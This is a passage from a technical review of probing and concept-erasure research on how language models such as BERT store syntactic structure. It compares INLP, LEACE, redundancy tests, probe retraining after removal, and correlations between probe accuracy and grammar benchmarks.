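| None | 0 | 76.8 | 94.1 | – |
| INLP | 779 | 9.7 | 8.7 | 4.7 |
| Mean projection | 41 | 14.3 | 79.5 | 94.0 |
| LEACE | 41 | 14.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |

Always guessing the most common label is 11.4% accurate, so removing 41 directions is nearly enough to remove the labels. In this rerun, INLP damaged word prediction less than removing the same number of random directions did. The two newer methods, mean projection and LEACE, damaged it more than removing random directions did, as expected if BERT uses the labels or something closely related to them. Adding the correct labels back brought word accuracy to almost 97% after mean projection or LEACE, compared with 87% after INLP.

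A theorem in *LEACE* (2023) explains why so few directions are enough. Let X be a word vector and Z its label. No linear classifier can do better than one that ignores X exactly when

E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every label i

which means that all the labels have the same average vector. The proof in one direction is short. For any convex loss, a linear classifier's expected loss is at least what it would be if every vector were replaced by the average for its label. If those averages are all equal, the classifier has nothing left to tell the labels apart.

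To hide a property from every linear classifier, it is therefore enough to remove the directions in which the labels' average representations differ. With 41 labels, there are at most 40 such directions, because the deviations from the overall average, weighted by label frequency, sum to zero. This limit comes from the number of labels, so it would be the same whether a model stored them in a small part of its space or repeated them throughout.

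INLP needs more directions because it removes the directions that a classifier uses, which may not be the ones along which the averages differ. Suppose a property y is 0 or 1, and a model stores it twice, as (y + e₁, y + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are independent noise with standard deviations of 1 and 3. The averages for y = 0 and y = 1 differ by (1, 1), but the best linear classifier weights the two numbers by (1, 1/9) because the first is less noisy.

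After INLP removes the direction (1, 1/9), the averages still differ by 0.88 along the remaining direction. A second round removes that direction too, and nothing is left of the two-dimensional space. Removing (1, 1) would have erased y in one step and kept the other direction.

Therefore, neither 738 nor 41 can be the size of a syntactic subspace. The way INLP chooses directions inflates the first number, and the second follows from the number of labels.

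The LEACE guarantee covers only linear classifiers, so a nonlinear one might still detect a property after its removal. *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) gives some reason to think that little useful syntax remains in this nonlinear form. It used LEACE to remove syntactic dependencies from models trained for translation and semantic parsing, and concluded from the effect on these tasks that most of the syntax the models use is linear. The removal only slightly reduced accuracy at translating single words, so removing syntax need not badly damage other abilities if the method is precise.

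A distance probe can also detect structure that LEACE leaves in place. If the difference between the vectors of two linked words is +v in half the cases and −v in the other half, its average is zero, and no linear classifier can use it to identify the link. But the squared length of the difference is the same in both cases. Erasing dependency labels may therefore leave the tree distances largely intact, and neither experiment tested this.

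### Redundant copies of the same information

Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, looked for redundancy in BERT. They considered a model whose vector consists of two identical copies of the syntactic information. A probe may learn to use one copy while the model's later layers use the other. If researchers then change only the probe's copy, the model's output stays the same, and they wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use syntax.

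To see whether BERT stores syntax in this way, Tucker and colleagues split its 768-number vectors in half. They estimated how much information each half contains about a word's depth in the parse tree, measured in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). At layer 4, the first half had 2.2 nats and the second 2.6, but the whole vector had only 2.7. Most of the information about depth in one half is therefore also in the other.

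The absolute numbers look too high. A vector can't contain more information about depth than there is uncertainty about depth. An uncertainty of 2.7 nats corresponds to about 15 equally common depths, but most words in ordinary sentences are within a few links of the root. If the estimator overfitted, it could have given similar values for both halves even if they share less than the comparison suggests.

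Even if the redundancy is real, the subspace could still be compact. A model could store depth along a single direction with equal weight on all 768 coordinates. Depth could then be read from either half of the vector, and the test would find almost complete redundancy, yet removing that one direction would erase depth from both halves. Tucker and colleagues' test shows that syntax is spread over many coordinates, but not how many independent directions it occupies.

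A rank-limited probe can still use multiple copies of the same information. Each row of B has a weight for each of the 768 coordinates, so 64 rows can average 12 copies of a 64-dimensional code as easily as they can read one.

Tucker and colleagues addressed this by applying dropout to the word vectors while training their three-layer nonlinear probes, so that the probes couldn't depend on a single copy. To test whether BERT uses syntax, they took ambiguous sentences such as *The man saw the girl and the dog [MASK] tall*. A plural verb fits the gap if the man saw both the girl and the dog, and a singular verb fits if *the dog* begins a new clause. They adjusted the word vectors step by step until the probe predicted one of the two parses, then ran the rest of the model on the adjusted vectors.

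Intervening with an ordinary tree-depth probe had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb, but a probe with dropout on 40% of its input produced a much larger effect in the expected direction. Dropout probes also revealed an effect in a version of BERT trained to answer questions, where an earlier study had found none. In two versions trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, no probe shifted the predicted probabilities by more than 1%.

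These probes were worse at predicting parse trees than the ordinary ones, but changing the vectors through them affected the model more. A rank sweep, which selects probes by score alone, therefore won't necessarily select the probe that finds the directions the model uses.

### Retraining the probe after removal

Training a new probe on what remains is a simple way to check whether a removal worked. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, did this for small models trained on artificial tasks, including tracking parity (whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even) and tracking how many brackets are open.

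Researchers often remove the single direction that a probe uses and take the effect on the model as a sign of whether the model needs the information. In Jiang's experiments, after one direction was removed, a new probe recovered to within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. For probes that used more than one direction, removing all of them didn't prevent recovery either.

Jiang then removed directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until probes did no better than chance or the number of directions removed reached a set limit. The limit was 256 directions for two pretrained models with 768 dimensions, and only 4 of 16 runs reached chance within it. Each average in the table covers four runs, and the last two columns give the share of its above-chance accuracy that the model lost.

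| Task (chance level) | Model | Probe before | Probe after | Loss | Loss with random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity (0.50) | Pythia-160M | 0.981 | 0.538 | 71% | 2% |
| Parity (0.50) | Mamba-130M | 0.980 | 0.635 | 89% | 1% |
| Open brackets (0.09) | Pythia-160M | 0.985 | 0.420 | 92% | 42% |
| Open brackets (0.09) | Mamba-130M | 0.987 | 0.492 | 71% | 10% |

These results are strong evidence that a probe's own directions are not the only ones that carry the information. In the parity task, removing one direction had little effect on the models' accuracy, but removing a few hundred eliminated most of it. Removing random directions had almost no effect. The one-direction test alone would therefore wrongly suggest that the models don't use the information. For Pythia on the bracket task, the comparison is much less clear, because removing a random third of the space already harms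 accuracy.

Jiang also concludes that a layer with 768 dimensions stores the information far more redundantly than one with 128. The number of directions removed is weak evidence for this, for the same reason as in *Amnesic Probing*. Parity has only two labels, so by the LEACE theorem, removing a single well-chosen direction would hide it from every linear classifier. In Jiang's example of redundancy, a property is stored as (y, y), and after a probe uses the first number, a new probe can recover y from the second. Removing the direction (1, 1) would erase both copies.

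The tasks are also far from natural syntax. A parse tree contains many distances, and there is little reason to expect a model trained on ordinary text to store them the way a small model stores a single running count.

### Trees in a reasoning task

Dawes and colleagues study a case closer to parse trees, a path-finding task on small binary trees. In a 14-billion-parameter model, probes trained on five separate parts of the data found very similar subspaces. A probe trained on trees one or two levels deep could also predict distances in trees three or four levels deep. Like transfer between languages, these results are evidence that the subspace is real.

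The researchers then removed six dimensions, five that predict distance and one that predicts depth, and retested the model on the problems. Accuracy dropped about as much as when they removed the six largest principal components of the model's vectors during reasoning. On school mathematics problems, removing the distance subspace lowered accuracy by 5.5 points, compared with 2.7 for a random subspace of the same size. In a chat model, the drops were 33.8 and 6.2 points.

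These probes improve with more than 10 principal components, so Dawes and colleagues don't claim that the signal is fully low-rank, although their abstract calls the subspaces low-dimensional. Keeping 50 components gave a better probe, but removing the subspace it found had much less effect on the model's output. They suggest that the additional directions either matter less to the model or mix the tree with noise.

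The larger probe's subspace may also have mattered less because the vectors barely vary along some of its directions. The components after the tenth together account for only about 10% of the variance, so a probe that relies on them may pick such directions. Removing these changes the vectors very little, whatever they encode. Jiang's experiments controlled for this by removing random directions with the same variance as the probe's. The same control at 10 and 50 components would show whether the additional directions are less important or just have lower variance.

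### A removal test for parse trees

No published study appears to have removed a distance probe's subspace from a model's vectors and then repeated the rank sweep on natural sentences. It would take little compute to fit a 64-row probe to BERT-base, remove the span of its rows, and rerun the sweep on the remaining 704 dimensions. If only the first subspace encodes syntax, UUAS should fall to about the level of an untrained model at every rank. If syntax is spread out as in the random-direction model, the second curve should look almost the same as the first.

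A drop to the untrained level would be convincing if removing 64 random dimensions had no such effect. A high second curve would be harder to interpret, because the rows of B might be the wrong 64 directions to remove, as (1, 1/9) was in the earlier example.

LEACE offers a way around this because it can remove a set of numbers as well as a label. Given the probe's 64 outputs, it would remove at most 64 directions and leave vectors uncorrelated with any of those outputs. That would erase exact copies of the same code elsewhere in the space, and most of any noisy ones. If a new probe could still recover the trees, the model would have to store them in at least two separate ways, and syntax would take up much more space than the plateau at 64 suggests.

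### Probe accuracy and grammatical behaviour

A compact subspace could exist without the model relying on it. In *Amnesic Probing*, a linear probe on BERT's final layer predicted with 85% accuracy whether a word begins a phrase, but removing this information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property hurt word prediction.

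*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* compared whole models to see whether those with higher UUAS do better on tests of grammar, as they should if distance probes measure syntactic ability. It used 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters and the BLiMP test, which consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. For example, one pair contains *The guests who conceal every waiter donate* and the same sentence with *donates*. A model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability.

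UUAS did not significantly predict BLiMP accuracy. The same was true of the orthogonal probe and of a third probe trained to find each word's head. UUAS was significantly related to accuracy in only one of BLiMP's 13 areas of grammar, the agreement of words like *himself* with the words they refer to. The researchers doubt this result because a control probe trained only on similarity of word meaning predicted accuracy on irregular word forms, which have no obvious connection to word meaning.

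They also compared individual sentences. To choose between *donate* and *donates*, a model should need the link between the verb and *guests*. In three of four difficult types of sentence, the probe and the model agreed in only 40% to 60% of cases for most models, where agreement means that the probe found the critical link and the model chose correctly, or that both failed. Agreement would be about 50% if the two were unrelated and at least one of them succeeded half of the time.

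A tight rank limit is unlikely to explain the low scores, since the distance probes had 256 rows, more than any of the reported plateaus for sentence syntax. But the study included only 32 models, and most of them had similar scores. The estimated slope is 0.133 with a p-value of 0.117, which implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.30. The study therefore rules out a strong relationship but not a modest one, since ten more points of UUAS could go with anything from a slight loss to three more points on BLiMP.

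The 32-model study states that its result "preempts" the question of whether models use the representations that probes find. This doesn't follow, because a comparison between models can only detect ways in which the models differ. If all 32 had a syntactic subspace and relied on it to the same degree, the differences in their BLiMP scores would have to come from something else, and the correlation with UUAS could be zero. Tucker and colleagues tested the question more directly by changing the vectors inside a single model, and for BERT they found that the model does use syntax.
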